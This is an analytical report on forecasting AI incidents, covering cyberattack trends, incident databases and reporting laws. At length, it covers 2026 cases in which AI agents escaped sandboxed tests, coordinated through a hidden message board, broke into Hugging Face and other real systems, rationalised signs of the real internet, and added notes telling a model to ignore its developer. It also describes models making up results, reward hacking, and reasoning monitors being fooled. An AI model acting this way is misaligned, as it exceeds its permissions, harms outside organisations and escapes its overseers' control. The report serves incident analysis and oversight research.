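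Most of the attacks used *agentic offensive frameworks*, programs that let an AI model plan and carry out a hacking attempt with ordinary security tools. Developers originally built them for authorised security testing. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC thought the weaknesses under attack were not new and that the tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". The same post credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little.

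Both descriptions can be right, because a fall in cost can produce many more break-ins without any new technique. Say a skilled hacker's time costs $100 per attempt and one attempt in 200 succeeds, so a break-in costs $20,000. If an agent makes the same attempt for $1 and succeeds equally often, a break-in costs $200, and thousands of organisations that have little to steal become worth attacking.

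Ability still matters in this example, because even a cheap agent has to succeed about as often as the hacker. The NCSC attributed the low cost largely to the wide availability of the frameworks, along with "cheap, capable open models" and illegal resale of access to commercial ones. The most likely explanation is therefore that cheap models had become good enough at routine hacking, and that the frameworks then gave many more people this ability. It is new to people who couldn't hack before, though skilled criminals have had it for years.

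In an earlier assessment, the NCSC had similarly predicted that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks until 2027, mainly by improving existing methods, and that capable open models would lower the barrier for less skilled groups.

Some attacks go beyond running standard tools. According to GreyNoise, an attacker used AI on August 31 to develop, test and use exploits for two vulnerabilities in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Writing an exploit takes more skill than trying stolen passwords. But GreyNoise had already linked the attacker's address to attacks on several other products since early July, so the attacker may have been a competent hacker using AI to save time.

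The count also depends on how easily AI-assisted attacks are detected. The NCSC described the frameworks as noisy and therefore easy to spot, so agents may account for a larger share of detected attacks than of all attacks. If future frameworks are stealthier, as the NCSC thinks possible, the number of recorded attacks could fall while the real number rises.

The surge is weak evidence that the strongest models had crossed a new threshold, since the attacks didn't require one. A test provided better evidence. On December 1, a week after its statement about familiar weaknesses, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. A forecaster who had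 taken the November surge as a sign of such a jump would have seemed right within days, although the attacks and the test showed different things.

More attacks this autumn also don't necessarily mean more attacks every year. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that defenders adopted earlier generations of hacking tools for their own security tests, and predicts that they will do the same with AI. If defenders find and fix their weak spots before attackers exploit them, the number of successful attacks could fall even as the models improve.

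### Reporting near misses to people who can act

Cybersecurity already has a way to report vulnerabilities before anyone has exploited them. Under *coordinated disclosure*, a researcher who finds a vulnerability tells the manufacturer privately, and the public hears about it once a fix is ready. Some companies pay for these reports through *bug bounties*.

Pauley and colleagues measured how well this works for the rules that let a network's security system recognise and block a particular attack. For 56% of the 63 vulnerabilities, a rule was available before the first attack. But the rules could have stopped 95% of the attack attempts, because most came later. Both figures are optimistic because they were calculated as if everyone installed each new rule immediately.

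Only eight of the 63 vulnerabilities had a rule before publication, and in five of those cases the rule-maker's own affiliate had found the flaw. Pauley and colleagues estimate that the scheme would protect more people if it gave rule-makers advance notice, raising the 56% to about 65%.

However, every extra person who hears about a flaw might leak it. In December 2021, public discussion of how to fix Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, led to attacks before most users had a warning or a fix. Rudis suspects that some attackers follow the work of bug-bounty researchers and manufacturers. If so, some of GreyNoise's surges happened because a disclosure was already on its way. Those surges would still give other defenders a useful warning, but they would not show that attackers had discovered the flaws themselves.

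Reports of blocked attacks are harder to collect, since a company gains little by publicising them. Jonathan Bair and co-authors have proposed rewarding organisations that report cyber near misses. Rewards should bring in more reports, but the count would then depend partly on the incentive to report, as it does with voluntary reports in aviation and nuclear power. Published details could also help attackers work out which of their methods defenders had noticed, a problem aviation doesn't have.

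Sensors can supply the timing that such reports lack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, compiled largely from reports by companies and researchers. In half of the cases Pauley and colleagues compared, their servers recorded attacks more than 30 days before the vulnerability appeared on the list.

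## What public AI incident databases can and cannot show

Nobody has built an equivalent of GreyNoise's sensors for AI incidents. Most public databases of these incidents depend on news stories, so they usually omit incidents that no journalist hears about.

### How incidents get into the databases

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report of an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, and editors group reports of the same event into one incident. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents, based on 5,300 reports, according to Abraham and colleagues. In September 2026 the newest entry on its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was number 1,697, though incidents are numbered in sequence and the latest number is only a rough guide to the total. That entry was about a former police officer in California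 who reportedly used a network of licence-plate cameras to track a woman he was seeing. Because the database covers such a broad range of events, a forecaster can learn little about agents from the total.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated monitor. It relies on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it caused harm. It classes events that could lead to harm as "hazards", a much wider category than near misses. In one machine-written entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a company reorganisation counts as a hazard because it "plausibly increases the chance of future AI incidents", even though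 no AI system had done anything.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to label incidents in the AI Incident Database by cause, type and severity. It doesn't collect incidents itself. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models met the low standard of matching the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other.

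None of the self-driving incidents in Abraham and colleagues' data had the top severity rating, not even the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 or the fatal Uber crash of 2018, apparently because the ratings measured the effect on national security. Barnett could weight aviation near misses by how often similar ones had ended in deaths, but nobody could do the same for AI with ratings like these.

Deciding what counts as one incident can matter even more. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching incidents in 2024 and twelve in 2025, a sixfold rise. But they estimated that the 2024 incidents involved two conversations and the 2025 incidents between 10,014 and 110,025, because some entries covered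 many people at once, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. By that estimate, conversations rose at least 5,000-fold, mostly because of how a few entries were written.

The database collects incidents from news reports, and coverage of its own claims can also encourage people to look for more cases and submit them. In early 2026 the database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* reported this as the finding of a study.

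### Registers of agent incidents

Several newer registers cover only AI agents, and their sizes differ widely. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counted 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) listed 487 records up to early September 2026. In October, the cyberattack tracker Hackmageddon added a live timeline, *Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

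Much of the difference comes from what each register includes. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Of the remaining 487 records, 285 are flaws that researchers reported privately or demonstrated themselves, nearly all without harming anyone. Another 110 involve real or attempted attacks. The other 92 are failures without an attacker, and these are the records comparable to Cyera's 188.

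Of those 92 failures, 87 caused harm, so the largest of these registers contains only five near misses in which an agent went wrong by itself. News outlets report when an agent deletes a company's live database, but usually not when one nearly does.

A single source can also produce a cluster. Kumar and colleagues identified 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. One security blog supplied 75 of them, none involving actual harm. If that blog published many reports in one month, the register would show a burst of agent incidents. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises the share of these records with actual harm from 24% to 40%. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the register to estimate failure rates.

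### What developers know and the public doesn't

Mawson reports that OpenAI alone disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside websites, more than the whole Vienna database contains. The total inside the companies is far higher. Mills reported tens of thousands of episodes in September, though Marcus (2026) points out in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* that most are not known to have caused real-world harm. Even if all 92 failures in the register came from these companies, the public would know about less than 1% of the total. Disclosing another 1% of incidents would then at least double the number of public reports.

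The internal figure is also hard to interpret because nobody has published a definition for it. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT 5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* reports that one OpenAI monitoring system raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest severity. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately provoking the agents. A company that counted alerts would get a very different total from one that counted confirmed escapes.

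Public databases also mostly cover incidents that happened after release, which is the wrong stage for finding leading indicators. According to MIT's *Incident overview*, only 2% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database happened before the system was released, whereas most of the agents in the first 2026 disclosures were being tested. Anthropic did not find out about its January break-in until August, so no public database could have listed it before then.

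Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many events are missing by comparing two lists. Suppose one register has 100 incidents, another has 60, and 30 appear in both. The first contains half of the second's incidents. If the two were compiled independently, the first probably contains about half of all incidents, so the total is about 200. But AI incident registers draw on much the same news and advisories, so they overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimated total too low.

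The share of incidents that get reported can be estimated better in fields where reporting is well established. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study that estimated that 91% of aircraft collisions with wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. Nobody can give a comparable figure for the share of AI agent incidents that are reported.

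### Self-driving cars: checking the news against official reports

California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its mileage once a year. Abraham and colleagues could therefore compare the news-based AI Incident Database with a nearly complete record. Of the database's 75 self-driving incidents, they checked those since 2019 against the official collision reports.

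The two monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123. The average delay of 170 days in news reports was not the main reason the correlation was low, since shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised it only to 0.199, which could still be chance.

The mismatch is partly due to small counts. The database had no more than four incidents in any month, while the official record had up to 22 collisions. By a rough calculation, even if journalists had chosen which collisions to write about at random, the correlation would have been only about 0.4.

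Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months in each series into six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and trend of the count. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some of those matches would happen by luck, so they calculated *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of months that would match if the two series were unrelated but each phase stayed as common. It was 9.7%, so kappa is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. The formula works like the skill score for GreyNoise's spikes, so 0.062 is barely better than chance.

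This comparison slightly understates how well the database agrees with the official series. The 54% of months with no recorded incidents could not match, because they fell in a phase that the official series never entered. In the other months, the phases agreed about 33% of the time, compared with roughly 21% expected by chance. That gives a kappa of about 0.15, which is still poor.

A changepoint test, which looks for lasting shifts, found five shifts in the official record and three in the database. Only two, in February 2021 and November 2024, appeared in both.

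Incident counts based on news reports can be badly misleading. The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars hit and dragged a pedestrian, and its reported collisions fell from six to eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, however, self-driving incidents rose slightly over the following six months. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to the extra media coverage, though it was well within what chance could produce. A forecaster relying on the database would have missed the removal of a large fleet from the roads.

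Mileage data cover December 2020 to November 2024. In that period, the database recorded 39 incidents and the cars drove 23.4 million miles in California, a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The number of incidents stayed flat over those four years, but the rate fell by about 1.1 per million miles. Abraham and colleagues infer that the number of incidents is due to growth in driving rather than greater danger per mile.

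That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. Even if the rate had not changed, a trend at least this steep would appear about 27% of the time. The incident count also includes some incidents outside California, while the mileage covers only California. Still, the data show that a flat count is compatible with a large improvement in safety, which nobody could have seen without the mileage.

Reading the incident reports worked better than counting them. Abraham and colleagues could tell from the text when Waymo and Cruise began to have incidents in California and when Cruise left. Those changes in fleet size mattered more than most of the monthly fluctuations. However, they also had the official record, so this wasn't a blind test.

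### Deepfakes: a possible early warning

Deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings of people) provide the best case for using incident databases as an early warning, even though nobody has to report them and there are no official figures on how many people make them. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The raw count stayed near zero through 2022 and jumped in 2023. After adjusting for exposure and public attention, they found a lasting upward shift in March 2022, about ten months before the jump.

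The analysis measured exposure by counting the stars given to eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where developers share software. A star works like a bookmark, and the analysis halved each star's weight every two years. It measured public attention by Google searches for "deepfake". A regression then predicted each month's incidents from these two measures and a smooth curve over time. The changepoint test checked for lasting shifts in the gap between actual and predicted incidents.

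Deepfake incidents are a favourable case. Those since 2021 have had a median reporting delay of one day, so their timing is much more reliable than that of self-driving car incidents. The rate also rose a lot, from about one incident every four months to more than six a month. Abraham and colleagues found a quiet period followed by a busier one under nearly all the settings they tried.

The date of the shift is much less certain. Repeating the analysis with GitHub stars losing half their weight in 6, 12 or 24 months put the shift between September 2021 and February 2022. With a lower penalty for adding changepoints, the main jump came in January 2023, at the same time as the jump in the raw count, so it gave no early warning.

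Very few incidents support the earlier date. From October 2021 to December 2022, the database had 0.7 deepfake incidents a month, or about ten altogether. The record before that is even sparser, which also undermines the paper's finding that a TikTok policy in August 2020 significantly reduced deepfake risk. That test compared the three months before the policy with the three months after, and at the usual rate each period would have contained less than one incident.

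The suggested cause doesn't fit well either. Abraham and colleagues connect the shift in March 2022 with the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. But they write in their appendix that Roop set off a "viral explosion" in 2023, the year after the shift.

The regression that found the shift used data up to September 2025, so nobody could have run this analysis in 2022. A fairer test would use only data up to the end of 2022 and check whether the shift was already visible.

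The biggest uncertainty is what GitHub stars measure. A star doesn't show whether anyone ran the program, how often, or for what purpose. The eight programs also leave out commercial apps and websites that let people make deepfakes without installing anything. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, its highest rate, but the rate adjusted for stars fell back to about its long-term average because stars had risen so much. Either each use of these programs had become less likely to cause an incident, or stars had grown faster than use. Abraham and colleagues do not determine which. Estimating how much people use AI agents from the popularity of agent software would have the same problem.

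### Forecasting the number of recorded incidents

A statistical model published in January 2026, which began as a hackathon project, forecasts that the AI Incident Database will record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. That is growth of 43% to 62% a year for five years. The model assumes that incidents grow exponentially, at a rate that changed around 2021, and gives more weight to recent years.

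The model's developers tested it by hiding the data for 2022 to 2024, predicting those years from earlier ones, and comparing the results with a forecast that simply extended the recent average. The model was not more accurate every year, but it was much more accurate in 2024, when incidents surged. This is weak evidence for its growth rate, because almost any model with built-in growth will outperform a flat forecast during a surge. The developers also used the errors from this test to set the width of their forecast range, so the test can't show whether the range is wide enough.

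The forecast looks reasonable so far. The database has 233 incidents for 2024 and, judging by its numbering, was adding roughly 500 a year by September 2026. Growth of 43% to 62% a year would have doubled the annual count, or slightly more, in that time.

Even a perfect forecast of recorded incidents would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous, because wider use and more diligent reporting also raise the count. The developers mention that one person compiled half of all the reports. If that person stopped, the count could fall sharply even if incidents were just as frequent. The model is also based on the assumption that growth never levels off, which becomes less realistic with each additional year forecast.

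### Which near misses companies must report

California's collision reports were useful because companies had to file them. The main AI laws have few such requirements for near misses.

Under the EU AI Act, companies must report "serious incidents". According to Sidhu and colleagues, these include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise. An event that could have killed someone but didn't is generally exempt.

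California's SB 53, which applies to a handful of leading developers, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm, so the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts only if it leads to death or injury. The fourth, which can be a near miss, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It doesn't apply if the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it. Companies have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

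New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, uses California's definition. An earlier version tied safety incidents to much greater harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it could qualify under SB 53 only through the fourth category. Whether it does depends on whether breaking out of a test environment counts as deceiving the developer, and on how much the break-in raised the risk of a catastrophe. Forecasters therefore can't assume that California's regulators will hear about every such case.

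The public may not hear about incidents even when they are reported to the government. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires public disclosure, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and reports under the EU AI Act go to separate authorities that have no duty to combine or publish them.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it. OpenAI has said that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misalignment, which is when a model acts against its developer's intentions. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed the EU code.

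OpenAI announced its own procedure for disclosing incidents on September 16, along with six newly disclosed incidents. As Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, any employee can flag a possible incident, and safety staff then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those that affect other companies, will take longer. An employee who favors disclosure can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them.

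The procedure covers near misses that no law covers, and OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when an incident's importance is unclear. The procedure should also shorten the time between discovery and publication, but it is voluntary, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. The slowest track will probably include many of the most serious cases, so mild incidents may appear first. OpenAI will probably also publish more reports after September 2026, even if its models behave exactly as before.

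Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine industries and found that reporting systems rarely both help people learn from mistakes and hold companies responsible for them. People report fewer of their own mistakes if they expect a fine. The FAA therefore runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, separate from its compulsory reports. AI could similarly have a confidential channel for near misses alongside compulsory reports of serious harm.

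### Triggers that combine several incidents

Most reporting rules apply to one incident at a time, so a cluster of mild incidents would not trigger them. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework intended to fix this. An assessor checks each incident against eight criteria and decides whether to escalate it for an international response, alert other countries, or discard it.

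The first two criteria exclude incidents that AI didn't cause and those outside the framework's scope, such as some military uses. The third sends the most dangerous kinds of incident straight to escalation, even if nobody has been harmed yet. These include the theft of model weights, a developer's loss of control over a model, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The remaining criteria cover patterns, the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

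Under the pattern criterion, an assessor checks whether an incident shares a root cause with earlier ones within a set period. The cause can be a technical fault, a capability of the models or a feature of the context. If the incidents share a cause, the assessor judges the severity of the whole group. EU rules already require financial companies to combine IT failures this way.

If several break-ins share a technical fault, such as the misconfiguration at Irregular, they are weaker evidence about the models. They are also more urgent to respond to, because one fault was exposing many organisations. The break-ins would suggest that models had crossed a threshold only if a shared capability explained them, and investigators would first have to rule out a technical fault.

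Applying the pattern criterion also requires data from several developers. If five companies each had one similar escape, none of them would see a pattern in its own records. Gomez and colleagues suggest sharing anonymised data, but even that would miss some patterns. For example, intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered a series of Russian influence campaigns that developers could not have found in their own systems.

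Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten cases. It escalated five, produced alerts for two and discarded three. The pattern criterion contributed to four of the five escalations. Two were Russian disinformation operations, which the framework escalated partly because they crossed borders and did damage that was hard to reverse. In the third, users of the chatbot Grok created sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. In the fourth, about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. In these last two cases, a single image or conversation would not have been severe enough to escalate.

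Escalation required a severity of at least four out of five, and neither the Grok case nor the ChatGPT case reached that level in any one category of harm on the written scale. The assessors had to judge that each case's combined harm across categories was severe enough. Other assessors might have decided differently, especially since MIT's two reviewers agreed so little on severity.

For ongoing harms, Gomez and colleagues recommend watching for abnormal changes in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses. This is similar to looking for clusters, and both methods need a reliable normal rate for comparison. They acknowledge that too few AI incidents have been recorded to establish one.

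Gomez and colleagues designed the framework before any developer disclosed the 2026 break-ins. An agent that escaped from a test and attacked another company would probably count as a loss of control, which the framework escalates after a single incident, without requiring a cluster.

The ten cases don't show how often the pattern criterion would raise a false alarm. Gomez and colleagues chose well-documented cases. They discarded three, one because it was military and two because AI was not a confirmed cause, so none of these exclusions tested whether the framework could identify a coincidence. Applying it to a few hundred ordinary entries from the AI Incident Database would give a rough false-alarm rate. Without that rate, a forecaster can't tell how much an escalation should change an estimate.

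## The 2026 incidents of AI agents acting outside their tests

Between July 21 and September 16, 2026, the public learned of break-ins and other unauthorised actions by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The disclosures form a cluster, but the incidents themselves go back to October 2025.

### When the incidents happened and when they became public

The OpenAI dates below come from OpenAI's August 26 technical report and from Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). Anthropic dated its own incidents, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) confirms Meta's disclosure.

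| Who ran the agents | What the agents did | Happened | Disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Uploaded files to public websites without asking | October 2025 and January 2026 | September 16 |
| Anthropic | Broke into outside systems (early version of Opus 4.6) | January 2026 | September |
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations' systems (three models) | April 2026 onwards | July 30 |
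| OpenAI | Reached the internet from sealed-off tasks and left each other messages | May 2026 onwards | August |
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | July 21 |
| Meta | Broke into real systems during a test before release | By early August 2026 | Early August |
| UK AI Security Institute | Took unauthorised actions on the live internet (Anthropic's Mythos 5) | By August 2026 | August |

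At least four of the seven incidents listed began before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took about eleven months to report the first uploads, and Anthropic took about eight to report its January break-in. A forecaster who plotted the incidents by publication date would have put both of these in September.

Even the date of a single attack depends on what counts as its start. Fortune (2026), citing information from Hugging Face, put the start at July 9. OpenAI later dated the first break-in to July 11, after its agents had spent two days looking for a way in.

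However, the spread of dates doesn't show that the incident rate was steady. Anthropic, at least, had been adding more kinds of test. The later incidents are also more serious. What OpenAI's agents did in July, for example, was much worse than uploading a file to a public website.

### How one disclosure led to the next

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face made the first disclosure on July 16, announcing that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had reported it to law enforcement. It didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible, and Anthropic began its search on July 23. By July 30, the programmer Simon Willison had written that this was "turning into something of a pattern" (Willison, 2026).

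At that point the pattern consisted of one attack and three older incidents that Anthropic had found because of it.

Anthropic's second search covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million (about 2%) with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude, Anthropic's own model, then reviewed those.

This search found nothing else as serious as the four known break-ins, which is reassuring, but automated searches can miss serious incidents. Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on its incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning kept describing its surroundings as a simulation.

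OpenAI's disclosures covered much milder cases. In one of the six from September 16, a model searched public code for leaked access keys, then made up earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones. In another, an unreleased model related to Astra added instructions to its own notes, including some to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 affected notes.

In one of the six, agents used an internal software service to leave each other messages during training. This appears to be part of the run-up to the Hugging Face attack, so adding all six to the July count probably counts it twice.

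More cases followed in late September. OpenAI's agents had posted users' images online, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack others, including American government sites. The companies were still investigating the tens of thousands of episodes that Mills reported on September 26, and Mills' unnamed sources thought the total could rise much higher.

The total includes failed attempts and some tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's four break-ins. The backlog is so large that the number of cases published in a given month depends largely on how fast companies review it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

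### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI has published enough dates to examine the Hugging Face case as the nuclear regulator would examine a reactor event, by counting the barriers left at each stage.

The attack came from ExploitGym, a test that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. But the agents could install software from a shared internal service, and they used this service to get out of the sandbox.

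The trouble started in training on May 12, two months before the attack, when an agent that lacked a file left a note in the shared service asking other agents for it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, until the service became an improvised message board. OpenAI staff then noticed three warning signs.

| Date | Sign | Response | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents reached the internet from sealed-off tasks | A team saw it, but the people who led the July response did not know how much it mattered | 46 |
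| June 27 | An alert about agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue | 14 |
| July 5 | An outage and a second alert; agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | Staff took the service offline and closed the route; tests resumed on July 7 | 6 |

An earlier sign also involved Hugging Face. On May 13 and May 26, agents in training misused access tokens, which work like passwords, that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. The second time, the agents used the tokens to create their own pages on the site. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this activity to the July attack, which came more than six weeks later.

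By July 8, one day after the tests resumed, agents had found another way onto the internet and rebuilt the message board. On July 11 they broke into Hugging Face and ran their own commands on 41 of its servers. Within 13 hours of first running commands on a server, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that the attack did no major damage to Hugging Face or its customers, but that a more critical target with weaker security might have suffered far more. The attack therefore counts as a near miss, even though Hugging Face was a real victim.

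OpenAI took over a week to notice that the agents had attacked Hugging Face. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data had been affected. On July 19, an alert about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems led it to start an investigation. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. If the agents had not also broken into OpenAI's systems, OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect them to the attack.

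### What a precursor system would have caught

A rule that treats any agent reaching the internet from a supposedly sealed sandbox as a precursor, whatever the agent does next, would have been enough to flag this in May. The nuclear regulator's criteria work this way, since it reviews a loss of grid power even if both generators start. The sandbox rule would have given OpenAI 46 days' warning. A rule based on damage would not have flagged anything until the outage on July 4, a week before the break-in.

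But OpenAI's main problem was communicating and acting on the signs, rather than detecting them. On June 27, on-call staff worked out that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route through the network, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage didn't know about the board or why it mattered. Babcock & Wilcox had similarly known about its sticking valves before Three Mile Island but hadn't warned the people who needed to know. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

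Outside authorities might not have helped either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the breach.

The probability of the July 5 event would have been difficult to estimate. Staff had closed the route that the agents used, and a nuclear analyst would normally treat a repaired barrier as a working one. But OpenAI was about to launch tens of thousands of agents. Suppose each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a new way out. With 20,000 agents, there would be an 86% chance that at least one would succeed, and it could then tell the others through a message board.

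The last barrier was the agents' own restraint. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. Over 90% of them soon joined in, although they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and a few refused. The agents were influencing each other, so this is closer to one observation of a group than to 533 separate tests of a model.

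OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It already used such monitors in much of its other work, but not on these tests. The claim is plausible, but it hasn't been tested blind, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. A forecaster would also need to know how often the same alarm goes off when no attack follows, which could be very often with tens of thousands of episodes to investigate.

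### The evidence for a common cause

The configuration mistake at Irregular led to Meta's case and all four of Anthropic's break-ins. Anthropic's prompts made the problem worse by telling the models they had no internet access and not specifying which systems were off limits.

The break-ins and the British case had only three causes: OpenAI's own test environment, the mistake at Irregular, and the UK AI Security Institute's test, which deliberately included internet access. They are still some evidence of a wider change, but much weaker evidence than a list of incidents from several organisations suggests.

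Anthropic's cases also look like accidents. In one scenario, the fictional company the model was supposed to attack had the same name as a real company's website, and the model attacked the real one. In another, the model couldn't reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. When Anthropic disclosed these cases in July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

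By September it had changed its mind, after its researchers read the transcripts more closely and reran parts of them with the evidence altered. They concluded that the models had tended to explain away clear signs that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their task recklessly. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. An internal research model stopped when it realised this, but continued the attack in most of the reruns.

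The new interpretation is about the models' behavior, not their abilities. Exploiting weak passwords takes little skill, so how long the models kept working is a better sign of ability. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5, the model that planted the malicious package, needed a phone number to get an email address. It looked for ways to pay for a number, failed, and then went back and found an email provider that didn't require one. A model that loses track of its plan after an hour couldn't have done this.

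Knowing when Irregular made the mistake would help forecasters interpret the timing of the incidents. If the connection was already open while Anthropic was testing much older models, the absence of earlier incidents would be good evidence that the models had changed. But if the mistake was new in January 2026, forecasters could learn very little from the timing.

### The evidence for a change in the models

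The Hugging Face case provides better evidence because more than one model took part. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and transcripts. About 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The three researchers estimated that 95% of the attackers ran on one unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models are comparable in scale, but OpenAI had trained the unreleased one to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

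The 95% means little without knowing how many agents OpenAI launched with each model. If the persistent model also ran 95% of the agents, the two models' agents were equally likely to attack. If it ran half of them, its agents were 19 times as likely to attack as the other model's.

OpenAI searched for transcripts of agents that had used the message board and found 1,074 from the persistent model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If 95% of the 700 attackers ran on the persistent model, about 62% of its agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This gap suggests a real difference between the models, but GPT-5.6 Sol's figure is based on only about 35 attackers, and agents that found the board at different times read different messages.

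Training could explain much of the difference. OpenAI trained the persistent model while the original message board and the unintended internet access still existed. Some of the training also rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. For example, one agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that, over one training run, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch and their unauthorised messages became more serious.

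The fault in OpenAI's environment is hard to separate from the change in the model, because the leaky service that gave the agents an opportunity in July had also given the model practice in May and June.

It is also unclear how much of the change was in ability. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, the less persistent model, reproduced a method of attack once it had been worked out. Inventing the method is harder than reproducing it, and the more persistent model did most of the inventing. But trying for longer also gives a model more chances to invent something.

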